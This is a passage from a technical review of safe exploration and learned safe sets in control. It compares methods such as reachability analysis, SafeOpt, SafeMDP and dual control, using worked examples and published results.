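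### How much the data enlarged the set

Mazouz and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems that must stay in a unit square, which they divided into 100 cells. The first system is linear. Each step halves both coordinates and adds the same control value, between 0 and 0.5, to each. A constant control u moves both coordinates towards 2u, so only controls near the ends of the range are dangerous. The second is a simplified car that moves 0.2 per step in any direction. The linear system has five control intervals and the car has 20, which gives 500 and 2,000 pairs of a cell and a control interval. The pair counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

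| System | Model | Pairs permitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | known dynamics | 468 of 500 | 93.6% |
| Linear | 500 data points | 444 of 500 | 88.8% |
| Linear | 2,000 data points | 456 of 500 | 91.2% |
| Car | 500 data points | 790 of 2,000 | 39.5% |
| Car | 1,000 data points | 802 of 2,000 | 40.1% |
| Car | 1,500 data points | 990 of 2,000 | 49.5% |

More data enlarged the set each time. With four times as much data, the linear system's set went from 24 pairs short of the one computed with known dynamics to 12 short. The car's set grew unevenly, by 12 pairs with the second 500 points and 188 with the third. Only one dataset of each size is reported, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to chance in the sampling. The upper bound on the linear system's probability of leaving the square was tighter with 2,000 data points than with the true dynamics, probably because of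 the solver's settings, according to the paper.

They give no figure for the car with known dynamics, but we can estimate one roughly by permitting a pair only if every state and heading in it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the square in the next step. This leaves 1,036 of the 2,000 pairs, or 52%. (The same count for the linear system gives 92.4%, close to the 93.6% they computed.) So with 1,500 data points the learned model already permitted nearly everything the grid allows, and more data could hardly have helped.

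The grid itself makes the computed safe set considerably smaller. With neither noise nor cells, the car can stay inside the square from about 76% of all combinations of position and heading. Smaller cells would recover some of the difference but require more computation. Each set took 70 to 100 seconds to compute on a laptop for the linear system, and between an hour and an hour and a half for the car.

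To check the guarantee, Mazouz and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 100 steps with randomly chosen permitted actions, and the system never left the square. This is reassuring but weak evidence for a limit of 1 in 10,000, since a true failure rate of 0.3% would still produce no failures in 1,000 runs about 5% of the time. They also tested the more important question of whether the permitted actions are safe even when the system makes the worst choices among them, using adversarial runs in which it always picked the action that pushed it towards the edge. The system left the square when it could use every action and stayed inside when it could use only the permitted ones.

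The experiments support the claim that a better model enlarges the safe set. They don't test whether a larger safe set gives a better model, because the data did not come from permissible strategies. A car that collected its own data would also have to wait an hour or more for each new safe set.

### Is the returned set maximal?

Mazouz and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops and that any set it returns contains only permissible strategies. They call the set maximal but don't prove that it is. If some risk is tolerated, there may be no largest set, but a small example shows that the algorithm can also miss a maximal one.

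Suppose a system starts in cell A or B. From A it can move to B or C. From B it can stay or move to C. From C it can only return to B, either by a safe route or by a shortcut that leaves the safe region one time in 1,000. With N = 100, the best barrier is 0 in A and B and 0.0005 in C. Three actions raise its expected value by 0.0005, the largest increase of any action: the move from A to C, the move from B to C, and the shortcut.

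If the algorithm happens to remove the move from A to C first, the other two still tie. If it then removes the shortcut, no danger is left and the algorithm stops. The move from A to C is now harmless, but it stays removed because the algorithm never restores a move.

A final pass would fix this by trying each removed pair again and keeping it if the guarantee still holds. One pass is enough, since a pair that fails will still fail after other pairs are added. The pass needs one linear program per removed pair, about as many as the original loop, so it would roughly double the computing time.

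The result would be maximal only for this grid and this test. The barrier gives a lower bound on safety, so a strategy that fails the test may still be safe enough.

### Other ways to compute a permissive set

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, also start with a grid and learn bounds on the transition probabilities from data. This gives them an interval Markov decision process. Their Gaussian process first passes its inputs through a neural network, which makes its predictions more precise. Their method needs no fixed number of steps and can handle rules such as "after getting wet, do not go to the charging station until you are dry". However, guarantees without a time limit require bounded noise, because unbounded noise eventually pushes any system out of a bounded region.

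For each state and action, the algorithm computes the highest probability of breaking the rule under any permitted strategy. It removes the actions whose probability reaches the limit, then starts again. According to a theorem in the paper, this keeps the maximal set of safe strategies because the algorithm never removes a potentially safe action.

That claim is too strong. Suppose the limit is 5%. In one state the system can stop safely or take an action with a 2% risk, which leads to a second state. There it can stop safely or take an action with a 4% risk, which leads to a third state with an unavoidable 2% risk. On its second pass, the algorithm combines the risks of two successive steps and gets 5.9% for each risky action, so it removes both. Removing only the 4% action would have kept the risk within the limit, because the first action's total risk would then be 2%. The safety part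 of the theorem is unaffected.

Reed and Lahijanian's largest test was a simulated Earth-observation satellite with six state variables and 35 possible actions. The model used 125,000 data points for each mode of operation. Building the grid model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes. Of 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random, all failed without the shield, and all survived ten orbits with it. The formal guarantee, however, covers only the next two one-minute steps. When they required the satellite to stay safe for ever, their algorithm found no safe actions.

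Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, replace greedy removal with an optimiser. They give each state-action pair a yes-or-no variable, and the optimiser finds the largest number of pairs that can be permitted together, whatever the true probabilities within the intervals. The resulting set is provably the largest by this count, although other sets may tie with it. In one of their examples, a more precise model enlarges the set. A robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 65%, and can use a fast action or a slower one. Only the fast action can be permitted when the transition probabilities are known to within 0.1, but both can be permitted when they are known to within 0.05.

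In a vehicle-navigation task, the method permitted about 97% of the available actions in states with a choice, compared with 33% for a single strategy. The computing time depends heavily on the problem. In this task it rose from 0.6 seconds for 279 states to 43 minutes for 567, but an obstacle course with 113,036 states took only 3.2 seconds. Huynh and colleagues take the intervals as given and leave combining the method with learning to future work. Their count can give some actions more weight than others, as can the penalties of Dräger and colleagues.

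### Reachability with a learned disturbance

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, collected their data in flight, while the safety mechanism was running. They started with a rough model of a drone and treated its errors as an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. They estimated this disturbance by fitting a Gaussian process to the difference between predicted and measured motion. They then used its 95% interval in each state as the range of disturbances that the drone must be able to withstand.

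Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set by treating control as a game against an opponent who picks the worst disturbance in a given range. It assigns each state a value V, the margin to the constraint that the controller can always maintain, even under the worst disturbance. States with V ≥ 0 are safe. The learning algorithm may take any action while V > 0, and the safety filter takes over at the boundary, where V = 0.

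This avoids the shared budget. Once the disturbance has a fixed range, safety within the game is absolute, so a largest safe set exists and the learner can mix safe actions freely. The remaining risk is that the range is wrong, and the choice among permitted actions does not increase that risk. A narrower range gives a larger safe set but is more likely to miss the true disturbance.

In one experiment, a drone had to follow a path between two heights, one of them close to the floor. It began with a cautious disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After 10 seconds of flight, it computed a new range and, about two seconds later, a new safe set. This set was too large because the model was based on too little data. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the predicted range, and a separate check on the model's reliability kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data,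 it computed a third set, smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the problem did not recur.

A real drone enlarged its safe set using data it had gathered safely. It eventually flew outside its first safe set, but never outside the last one. At times, more data also correctly shrank the set, so the size of a learned safe set is a poor measure of progress unless the model behind it is reliable.

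The drone also learned only about the places it visited during its task. Fedorov and Candelieri (2018), in *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem*, found a similar limitation with a simulated pendulum, which stayed safe but learned little about parts of its safe set. They therefore occasionally moved its target to the state in that set where the model was least certain.

### Confidence and computing time

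The 95% in the drone experiment applies to each state separately, so the probability that the range is right in all states at once may be much lower. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for the whole set. Its method also needs no rough initial model and lets the uncertainty depend on the action as well as the state. The paper gives two error bounds, one covering every state and action and the other covering only the grid points that the solver uses. The table shows the share of the true safe set that each bound recovered from the same 100 noise-free observations of a simulated system.

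| Required confidence | Bound for all states and actions | Bound for grid points only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 99% | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 99.9% | 48.7% | 68.3% |

The recovered share varies between 49% and 79% with no change in the data, partly because the bounds are conservative. At a required confidence of 50%, the bound for all states and actions held on the grid with a probability of 99.7%. A designer can therefore enlarge a safe set by collecting more data, accepting less confidence or proving a tighter bound, though only collecting data gives the system new information.

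The computation needed for reachability on a grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) updated the safe set of a simulated drone with ten state variables in 3.3 minutes on average. They split the model into two parts with four variables each and one with two, started each update from the previous safe set, and computed a coarse solution before refining it. Splitting the model made the calculation possible, but it gives exact results only if the parts do not depend on each other in certain ways.

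For small systems, computing time is almost no longer a problem. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a standard problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, and one with four in 16 milliseconds. At that speed, a robot could recompute its safe set at every control step. But the four-variable problem already uses a grid of nearly a million cells, and the same resolution with ten variables would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ cells.

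Neural networks can approximate the safe set without a grid, but this makes safety harder to guarantee. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a safety filter for a model racing car that uses more than 16,000 sensor inputs and transferred from simulation to a physical car. *ConDR* (2026) notes that such networks are exact only when their error is zero everywhere, and trains them to err towards a smaller safe set. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, test a learned set after training and keep the largest part that they can certify at the required probability.

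Some networks also take the size of the disturbance as an input, so one network covers many conditions. *From Space to Time* (2025) warns that an earlier design of this kind assumed the same disturbance limit everywhere and would not stay safe where disturbances vary from place to place. This matters for a system that learns while operating, because its model is always more certain in some places than in others.

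## How the safe set and the model enlarge each other

The third premise describes a loop in which more data improve the model, a better model enlarges the safe set, and a larger safe set allows more data collection. The drone of Fisac and colleagues completed this loop only twice. In some cases the loop continues until the certified set fills all of Ω, and in others it stops almost immediately. The outcome depends largely on what information the system has before it starts.

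### Returnability

A learner that moves around can end its own exploration by going somewhere it cannot leave, even if it breaks nothing. Most exploration algorithms ignore this because they assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some strategy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it was.

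They turn the assumption into a requirement. The designer picks a home state, and a strategy counts as δ-safe if, when someone recalls the system at a random moment, a return strategy brings it home with probability at least δ. The same return strategy has to work across all the possible worlds that make up this probability, because knowing that some way back exists is not enough if the system doesn't know which one to take.

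Returnability is stricter than staying in Ω. It would keep the spaceship out of the safe position that it can never leave, so it protects later data collection, which staying in Ω does not. But it also forbids one-way moves into places that are large and harmless. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers who avoid a valley with no lift. The rule keeps them out even if the valley has better snow than the mountain.

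Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe strategy exists is NP-hard in general, so restricting exploration to exactly the set of δ-safe strategies is impractical. Their proof encodes a logical formula as the explorer's road home. Each clause becomes a stretch of road with three parallel lanes, one for each part of the clause, and a lane is open only if its part is true. The explorer considers every assignment of true and false equally likely. The road is open in at least one possible world exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

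The problem is hard because one variable can open or close lanes in many places, so the places are correlated. Treating them as independent would make the problem easier, but Moldovan and Abbeel keep the correlations because without them the explorer could learn about a place only by going there.

Their practical method replaces the possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty wherever the possible worlds differ. It first finds the best strategy for returning in the average world, then the best exploration strategy that still passes the safety test. Every strategy that passes is δ-safe, although some δ-safe strategies fail the test. They tried the method on a simulated rover exploring 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain, where the rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as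 entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

Relaxing the requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover collect nearly five times as much information. Dropping the requirement altogether yielded the least information, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Relaxing it therefore helped only while it still kept the rover out of traps.

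### Growing outwards from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler problem without movement. A system tries one setting after another from a finite list, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for an injured spinal cord, and measures a noisy score for each. Every setting it tries must have a true score of at least h. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change between similar settings.

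Their algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the measurements and takes the lower end of its confidence interval as a guaranteed score ℓ for each setting. A setting at distance d from a certified one must score at least ℓ − L·d. If this is no lower than h, SafeOpt certifies the new setting too. More measurements raise ℓ towards the true score, so SafeOpt can certify settings farther from each certified one, then use those new settings to certify others.

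Suppose a machine has a dial with seven settings, one unit apart. Any score of 0 or more is safe, and L is 1. The system starts at setting 0.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Distance certified with error 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Distance certified with error 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

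All seven settings are safe. If the system can measure scores only to within 0.3, it certifies settings 1 to 4 and then stops, because measuring setting 4 shows that settings within 0.9 units of it are safe, and setting 5 is 1 unit away. If it repeats its measurements until the error is 0.1, it certifies the rest. But if the designer can guarantee only L = 1.25, even a perfect measurement of setting 4 covers just 1.2/1.25 = 0.96 units, so the system never gets past setting 4, however much data it collects.

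Sui and colleagues define the reachable set by applying this rule repeatedly until it adds no new settings. They show that no algorithm that learns the scores only to within ε can certify that a setting outside the reachable set for that ε is safe. SafeOpt comes close to this limit. With high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of measurements, finds one whose score is within ε of the best in the reachable set. The number of measurements in this guarantee grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly with 1/ε².

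SafeOpt always measures the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. In simulations, a variant that only sought high scores sometimes got stuck because it ignored mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, which it needed to measure to enlarge the set.

### Adding movement

A rover can't jump from one setting to another, so Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined SafeOpt with returnability. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, the learner knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state joins the safe set only if

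- the scores of certified states show that it is safe,
- the learner can get to it from the current safe set, and
- a path through states certified as safe leads back.

Because the learner knows the transitions, it can find the returnable states with an ordinary graph search, and the problem is no longer NP-hard. Repeating the three tests until nothing changes gives the largest set that any method can certify without visiting unsafe states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP finds this entire set up to the measurement error ε.

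They tested SafeMDP on Martian terrain from the same location, an area of 120 m by 70 m with a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the returnability test, the rover quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it eventually attempted an unsafe slope. A third version kept both tests but measured the most uncertain transitions whether or not they could enlarge the safe set, and it covered only a small part of the area. (Full exploration is more than many tasks need, and *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) explores only as far as a goal requires.)

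The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. For 525 measurements and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives intervals hundreds of standard deviations wide, so almost nothing could be certified as safe. Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations and aimed for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. The theorem also needs a bound on how irregular the safety function is, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that it is unclear how to obtain one reliably.

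### Expansion with a Lyapunov function

SafeMDP learns where the hazards are in a world with known dynamics. For a robot, the constraint may be known but the dynamics unknown. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) treats this case with a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. If the energy falls at every step from every state below some energy level, the system's energy can never rise above that level, and the states below it form a safe set.

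With a learned model, the energy has to fall for every next state within the model's confidence interval. Suppose the state is the distance from rest, the energy equals that distance, and the model predicts that each step halves it. From distance 2 the predicted next distance is 1, so the state passes the test only if the model's margin of error there is below 1. A margin of 1.2 is too large, but measurements at distance 1.5 might reduce it to 0.8, and the state would then pass. Once every state out to distance 2 passes, the system may collect data there, which narrows the intervals further out. Berkenkamp and colleagues improve both the strategy and the model as the region grows.

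A Lyapunov function guarantees a form of returnability because the certified strategy always steers the system back towards rest. This is stricter than safety requires. A car that circles a track for ever is safe, but this kind of certificate does not cover it because the car never comes to rest. The shape of the energy function also limits the region. Only whole levels can be certified, so a problem in one direction limits expansion in all the others.

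### The equilibrium

None of these methods identifies the largest safe set that exploration could reach when the dynamics are unknown. Yang and colleagues do this for deterministic systems. They use the term "feasible zone" for a certified set of state-action pairs in which every next state that the uncertain model allows also has a permitted action. The model must be well calibrated, meaning that it always allows the true next state.

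Exploration alternates between two steps:

1. Find the maximum feasible zone under the current model. For each pair, an algorithm works backwards from the constraint to find how soon the system could be forced into a violation if the worst possible next state always occurred. The zone consists of the pairs for which this never happens.
2. Find the least uncertain model for that zone. The system tries every pair in the zone and records what happens, so each of those pairs now has only one possible next state. It then uses the Lipschitz constant to rule out next states for pairs outside the zone.

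The second half of step 2 makes expansion possible. If a recorded pair leads to state y, a pair at distance d from it must lead to a state within L·d of y, which rules out any candidate further away. Dropping every impossible candidate is computationally hard, since it is equivalent to finding cliques in a large graph. Yang and colleagues therefore drop a candidate only if it is too far from all the possible next states of some other pair. This never removes the true next state as long as L is large enough, but it can leave impossible ones in the model.

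Step 2 only removes candidates, so the model never becomes less precise. The zone never shrinks, because a pair whose possible next states were all acceptable still passes when some of those states are ruled out. With finitely many states and actions, the process must therefore stop. At the stopping point, the zone is the largest that the model allows, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration. They prove that the model at each stage depends only on the initial model and the current zone, so reaching that zone gradually does not make the model less precise.

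This kind of monotone growth depends on keeping every earlier conclusion, which SafeOpt also does by intersecting all its past confidence intervals. A set that never shrinks is an advantage only if those conclusions were right. The drone of Fisac and colleagues estimated its disturbances from scratch each time, so its safe set could shrink, which is how it recovered from a set that was too large.

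Yang and colleagues also assume that a run can start from any state. This avoids the problem SafeMDP was built to solve, which is that a system may get stuck in a part of the feasible zone that it can enter but not leave. A rover that is placed once and cannot be reset might never visit every state-action pair in its zone, so the equilibrium is an upper limit for it.

### Why data must apply beyond the zone

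Yang and colleagues prove by contradiction that growth requires information about pairs outside the zone. Suppose a zone is already at its maximum and the new model rules out no next states for pairs outside it, yet some group of those pairs can now join. All their possible next states must lie in the enlarged zone. Their possible next states were the same under the old model, so they could have joined before, and the zone was not at its maximum.

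Because all the data come from inside the zone, Yang and colleagues conclude that the dynamics must be continuous in some form, and they assume a Lipschitz constant. This formalizes what Moldovan and Abbeel had said about correlated uncertainty.

The proof requires only that the data apply outside the zone, though, and knowledge of a machine's physics can ensure this as well as continuity can. If an engineer knows that a car's brakes deliver the same deceleration at every speed, one gentle stop is enough to calculate the stopping distance at all speeds without a Lipschitz constant, because the unknown is a single number that appears everywhere in the model. Such knowledge can make data useful much further from where they were collected than continuity does, but it is also a stronger assumption.

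### Where growth stops

Yang and colleagues ran their algorithm on three simulated systems, and it violated no constraints. The first is a double integrator, a point that moves along a line while the action changes its speed. Position, speed and action are whole numbers, and both position and speed must stay within set limits. The initial model allows an error of up to 2 in every next state, except in a small region near rest, where it is exact. The second is a pendulum that must stay close to hanging straight down. The table shows how much of the true maximum zone the algorithm recovered.

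| System | Change from the default | Rounds | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | none (L = 1.73) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | initial error of 10 | 11 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | L = 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Double integrator | smaller known region | 2 | 0.44% |
| Double integrator | known region removed | 1 | 0.04% |
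| Pendulum | none | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | initial error of 4 instead of 3 | 6 | 10.10% |
| Pendulum | larger known region | 7 | 62.71% |
| Pendulum | smaller known region | 1 | 2.55% |
| Pendulum | L = 4 instead of 3 | 1 | 8.55% |

The double integrator's true maximum zone contains 2,499 state-action pairs, counted from the published dynamics, so 0.04% is a single pair. With the known region removed, the model is still exact at one point, where the system is at rest at the origin and the action is to do nothing. The model can certify only this action, and its result is already known. The first round of data therefore adds nothing, and exploration ends. The car whose brakes might have no effect was in the same situation.

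With the default known region, the first zone has 21 pairs, or 0.84%. At L = 2.50 the zone never grows, and at L = 2.00 it gains only six pairs. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73, so an overestimate of 16% stops nearly all growth, while an overestimate of 10% only slows it.

The grid probably explains why the change is so sudden. If a recorded pair leads to state y, then a neighbouring pair, one unit away, must lead to a grid point within L of y. Nine points qualify at both L = 1.73 and L = 1.90, but 13 qualify at L = 2.00. That is as many as in the initial model's range for a typical pair, so the rule removes far fewer candidates. A cautious L protects against false certificates, but too much caution leaves the system unable to learn anything about the pairs next to its zone. On another grid, the threshold would be different but the problem would remain.

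For the double integrator, the error in the initial model did not affect the final result, and making it five times as large added only three rounds. For the pendulum, increasing the error from 3 to 4 cut the final share from 52% to 10%.

Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons why the pendulum stopped at about half. The equilibrium itself may be smaller than the true maximum zone, or the simplified version of step 2 may have stopped the process before the equilibrium. They don't determine which. The larger known region raised the share to 62.71%, so 52% is at least not a limit set by the pendulum alone. (There also seems to be a misprint. With the published time step, one unit of torque moves the next state by 4.5 grid cells, which is more than the assumed Lipschitz constants allow.)

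The third system, a unicycle moving at constant speed, had to avoid a rectangular obstacle. It reached 95.78% in ten rounds without any region of exactly known dynamics. The zone could start from states where the unicycle was already past the obstacle and heading away, because these are safe even under a rough model. It then spread back towards the obstacle. States level with the obstacle were the hardest to certify because an uncertain next state could lie inside it, which probably explains much of the remaining 4%.

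All three systems are small enough for a computer to list every state-action pair. In the worst case, the time for step 2 grows with the cube of the number of pairs, so step 2 could take eight times as long with twice as many pairs.

### Safe regions with a gap between them

The dial stopped at a narrow point between safe settings, where better measurements could help. They can't help with a real gap. Suppose an unsafe setting lies on the line between a certified setting and a safe one further away. The guaranteed score ℓ − L·d falls with distance and must be below h at the unsafe setting, so it is also below h at the further one. SafeOpt can go around the unsafe setting if a safe route exists, but it can't certify anything on the far side directly.

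Yang and colleagues note that the maximum feasible zone can also consist of separate regions. Exploration will then probably fill only the region where it started, and to explore another region, someone would have to restart the system inside it.

Such gaps are common when the settings are the parameters of a strategy. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that separate safe regions occur even in linear systems. A controller might be safe with weak or strong corrections but not with those in between. SafeOpt evaluates each parameter setting as a whole, so if it started with weak corrections, it would stay with them even if strong ones worked better.

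GoSafe can find safe settings beyond an unsafe region by monitoring the system's state while it tries a new setting. If the system comes close to danger, the algorithm switches back to a strategy known to be safe from that state. This makes the trial safe even if the new setting would be unsafe by itself. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to systems with many state variables and tested it on a robot arm. They present their algorithm as the first that can safely find the best overall strategy in such systems.

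This works because the gap exists only between parameter settings. The machine passes through a connected set of states from which it can recover, though switching safely still requires knowing which states those are. If dangerous states separate two regions of the state space, switching strategies won't help, because the machine would have to pass through those states to get across. The gap is a good reason to describe a safe set by states and actions instead of parameters. A list of the actions permitted in each state includes every safe way of switching between strategies, so the gap between weak and strong corrections doesn't block a learner that uses the list.

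### Random dynamics

The equilibrium theory covers deterministic systems, and SafeMDP requires deterministic transitions. Wind and slippery ground make returning home harder to guarantee, because a single action can lead to several places.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP to a robot that knows the probability of each outcome but not which states are safe. A state counts as returnable if some action has a chance of bringing the robot closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it outside the returnable states. The robot may skid off its path many times, but it can try again from wherever it ends up, so with finitely many states it eventually gets back with probability 1. Before sending the robot to a new state, the algorithm also checks every other state where the robot might end up.

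Like other guarantees without a time limit, this one requires bounded noise. For continuous states with Gaussian noise, Shinde and colleagues check that the states the robot will probably reach are safe, but they drop the guarantee that it can return, so it could reach a state where it has no certified action left. This is usually acceptable for a robot arm that can stop where it is, but a car at speed can't stop immediately.

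When no state can be added to the safe set, their method can lower the required confidence by 1% at a time, down to a fixed minimum. The safe set then grows again even though the robot has learned nothing new, so this is a different kind of growth from the one in the third premise. Lowering the confidence may be worth the risk when the alternative is to give up on the task.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) assumes less, since the learner starts without knowing the dynamics or the probability of staying safe. The dynamics must be smooth, and the learner needs one strategy that it knows is safe and ends where someone can reset the system. It runs each strategy many times to estimate the probability that the system is safe at each moment and the probability that it ends where a reset is possible. It then tries the most uncertain strategy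 for which the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that the process stops and that the estimates are accurate for every strategy in the final set. The guarantee can require a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of strategies by eight and the number of runs assumed for each by up to 512. Their theorem gives no guarantee about the size of the final set, whereas Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach.

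In one simulation, a vehicle crossed an area with a patch of strong turbulence. When the learner had to be safe and resettable with a probability of at least 90%, its predicted probabilities of safety for randomly chosen strategies had a mean squared error of 0.70. Without the requirement, the error was 0.002. The estimates fall towards zero far from the data, so most of the error probably came from strategies that the learner had never tried and treated as unsafe by default.

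Strategies whose true probability is just above the limit are especially hard to certify because their confidence intervals must be very narrow. Brogat-Motte and colleagues observe that such strategies can act as bottlenecks and stop exploration even inside a connected safe region, as setting 4 on the dial did.

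## Whether a larger safe set yields more useful data

A system can try everything in a larger safe set that it could try in a smaller set contained within it, so its best available experiment is at least as good. Yang and colleagues' proof that a larger zone gives a less uncertain model also relies on this containment, because their system tries every state-action pair in the zone. Most learners try only a small part of what their set permits, so whether they learn more from a larger set depends on which actions they pick and whether those actions reveal anything new.

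### Why inputs have to vary

Suppose a machine has one state variable x and one input u, and its next state is x′ = ax + bu, where a and b are unknown. Its controller always applies u = −0.5x, and the engineer sees x shrink to 0.6 of its size at every step. This is consistent with a = 1 and b = 0.8, but also with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, or with a = 0.6 and b = 0, in which case the input has no effect. Collecting more data with this controller would not show which values are correct, because the input never varies independently of the state.

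Control engineers call the missing property persistence of excitation. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) gives the usual condition for linear systems. If z is the vector of all state variables and inputs at one moment, the sum of the expected products zzᵀ over time must be at least cI for some c > 0, where I is the identity matrix. This means that no weighted combination of states and inputs may stay at zero throughout. The controller above violates this condition because it keeps u + 0.5x at zero.

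If −0.5x is the only safe action in each state, the machine can never meet this condition. Allowing actions within a narrow band around −0.5x, such as ±0.1, is enough to separate a from b. Widening the band further affects how fast the machine learns, but not what it can learn in principle.

Chatzikiriakos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the data that any reliable method needs to pick the true system from a list of candidates. In one of their examples, the two candidates differ only in how strongly one variable affects another, 0.1 or 0.2. With a noise variance of 1 and a required confidence of 95%, the bound is about 212 steps for inputs of typical size 1 and about 42 for inputs of typical size 3. A safe set that allows larger inputs can therefore save a lot of time.

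But the gain disappears if the learner uses the extra freedom badly. Suppose the machine has nine more inputs, which drive parts that the engineer already understands. A learner that spreads the same total effort randomly over all ten inputs needs at least 223 steps, even with the larger limit. It would have done slightly better with the smaller limit and the right input. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues also find systems where random inputs are the best possible, so careful experiment design does not always help.

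A system can stay safe without any of this variation. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) describes a controller that keeps a system safe without persistent excitation. In one of its examples, the system moves at nearly constant velocity and stays safe, but its parameter estimates never reach the true values. In another, the system has to curve around an obstacle. Turning excites both unknown parts of the dynamics, so the estimates converge.

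How long a system has to keep probing depends on whether its unknown parameters change. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) contrasts persistent excitation, which requires variation in every time interval, with finite excitation, which requires it only in a limited number of measurement windows. If the parameters are constant, the system can probe for a while and then stop. The paper's method keeps every parameter value consistent with the measurements and a known error bound, so it never discards the true value, even if the data are poor. However, only varied data can eliminate many of the wrong values.

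### When caution stops learning

A controller that learns while it works should keep the system close to its target and also find out how the system responds. These goals can conflict, because the first usually calls for small inputs and the second for large ones. The study of this conflict is called dual control, and Alexander Feldbaum began it in 1960.

Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, shows what happens to a controller that takes its uncertainty into account but considers only the next step. Suppose the next output is bu plus noise, and the controller wants it to equal 1. Its estimate of b has mean b̂ and variance p. The expected squared error is (b̂u − 1)² + pu² plus a constant, so the best input is

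u = b̂/(b̂² + p).

When b̂ = 1, the controller applies an input of 1 if there is no uncertainty (p = 0), 0.5 if p = 1, and 0.1 if p = 9. The information that a measurement gives about b grows with the square of the input, so a measurement at p = 9 gives a hundredth as much information as one at p = 0. If b changes over time, the uncertainty about it can grow faster than such weak measurements reduce it, and the controller then reduces its input further. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

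This controller has no safety constraint and already leaves available inputs unused, so a larger safe set would not help it. The designer has to add an incentive to probe.

In principle, a controller can weigh how much probing worsens control now against how much it improves control later, but Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that computing the optimal balance is intractable. Practical methods approximate it. Ritschel lists several approximations, including a minimum input size, a term in the objective that rewards certainty, and a probing signal added to the normal input.

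A probing signal still has to be safe. *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems* (2018) divides the input into a part that regulates the system and a part that excites it. The regulating part treats the exciting part as a disturbance of limited size and keeps the system within its constraints for any such disturbance, so the designer can choose any probing signal within the limit. A larger safe set improves the data most directly by allowing more distance from the constraints, which leaves room for larger probes. In a linear system, doubling a probe's size roughly quadruples the information it provides.

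### A shield that learns while the agent explores

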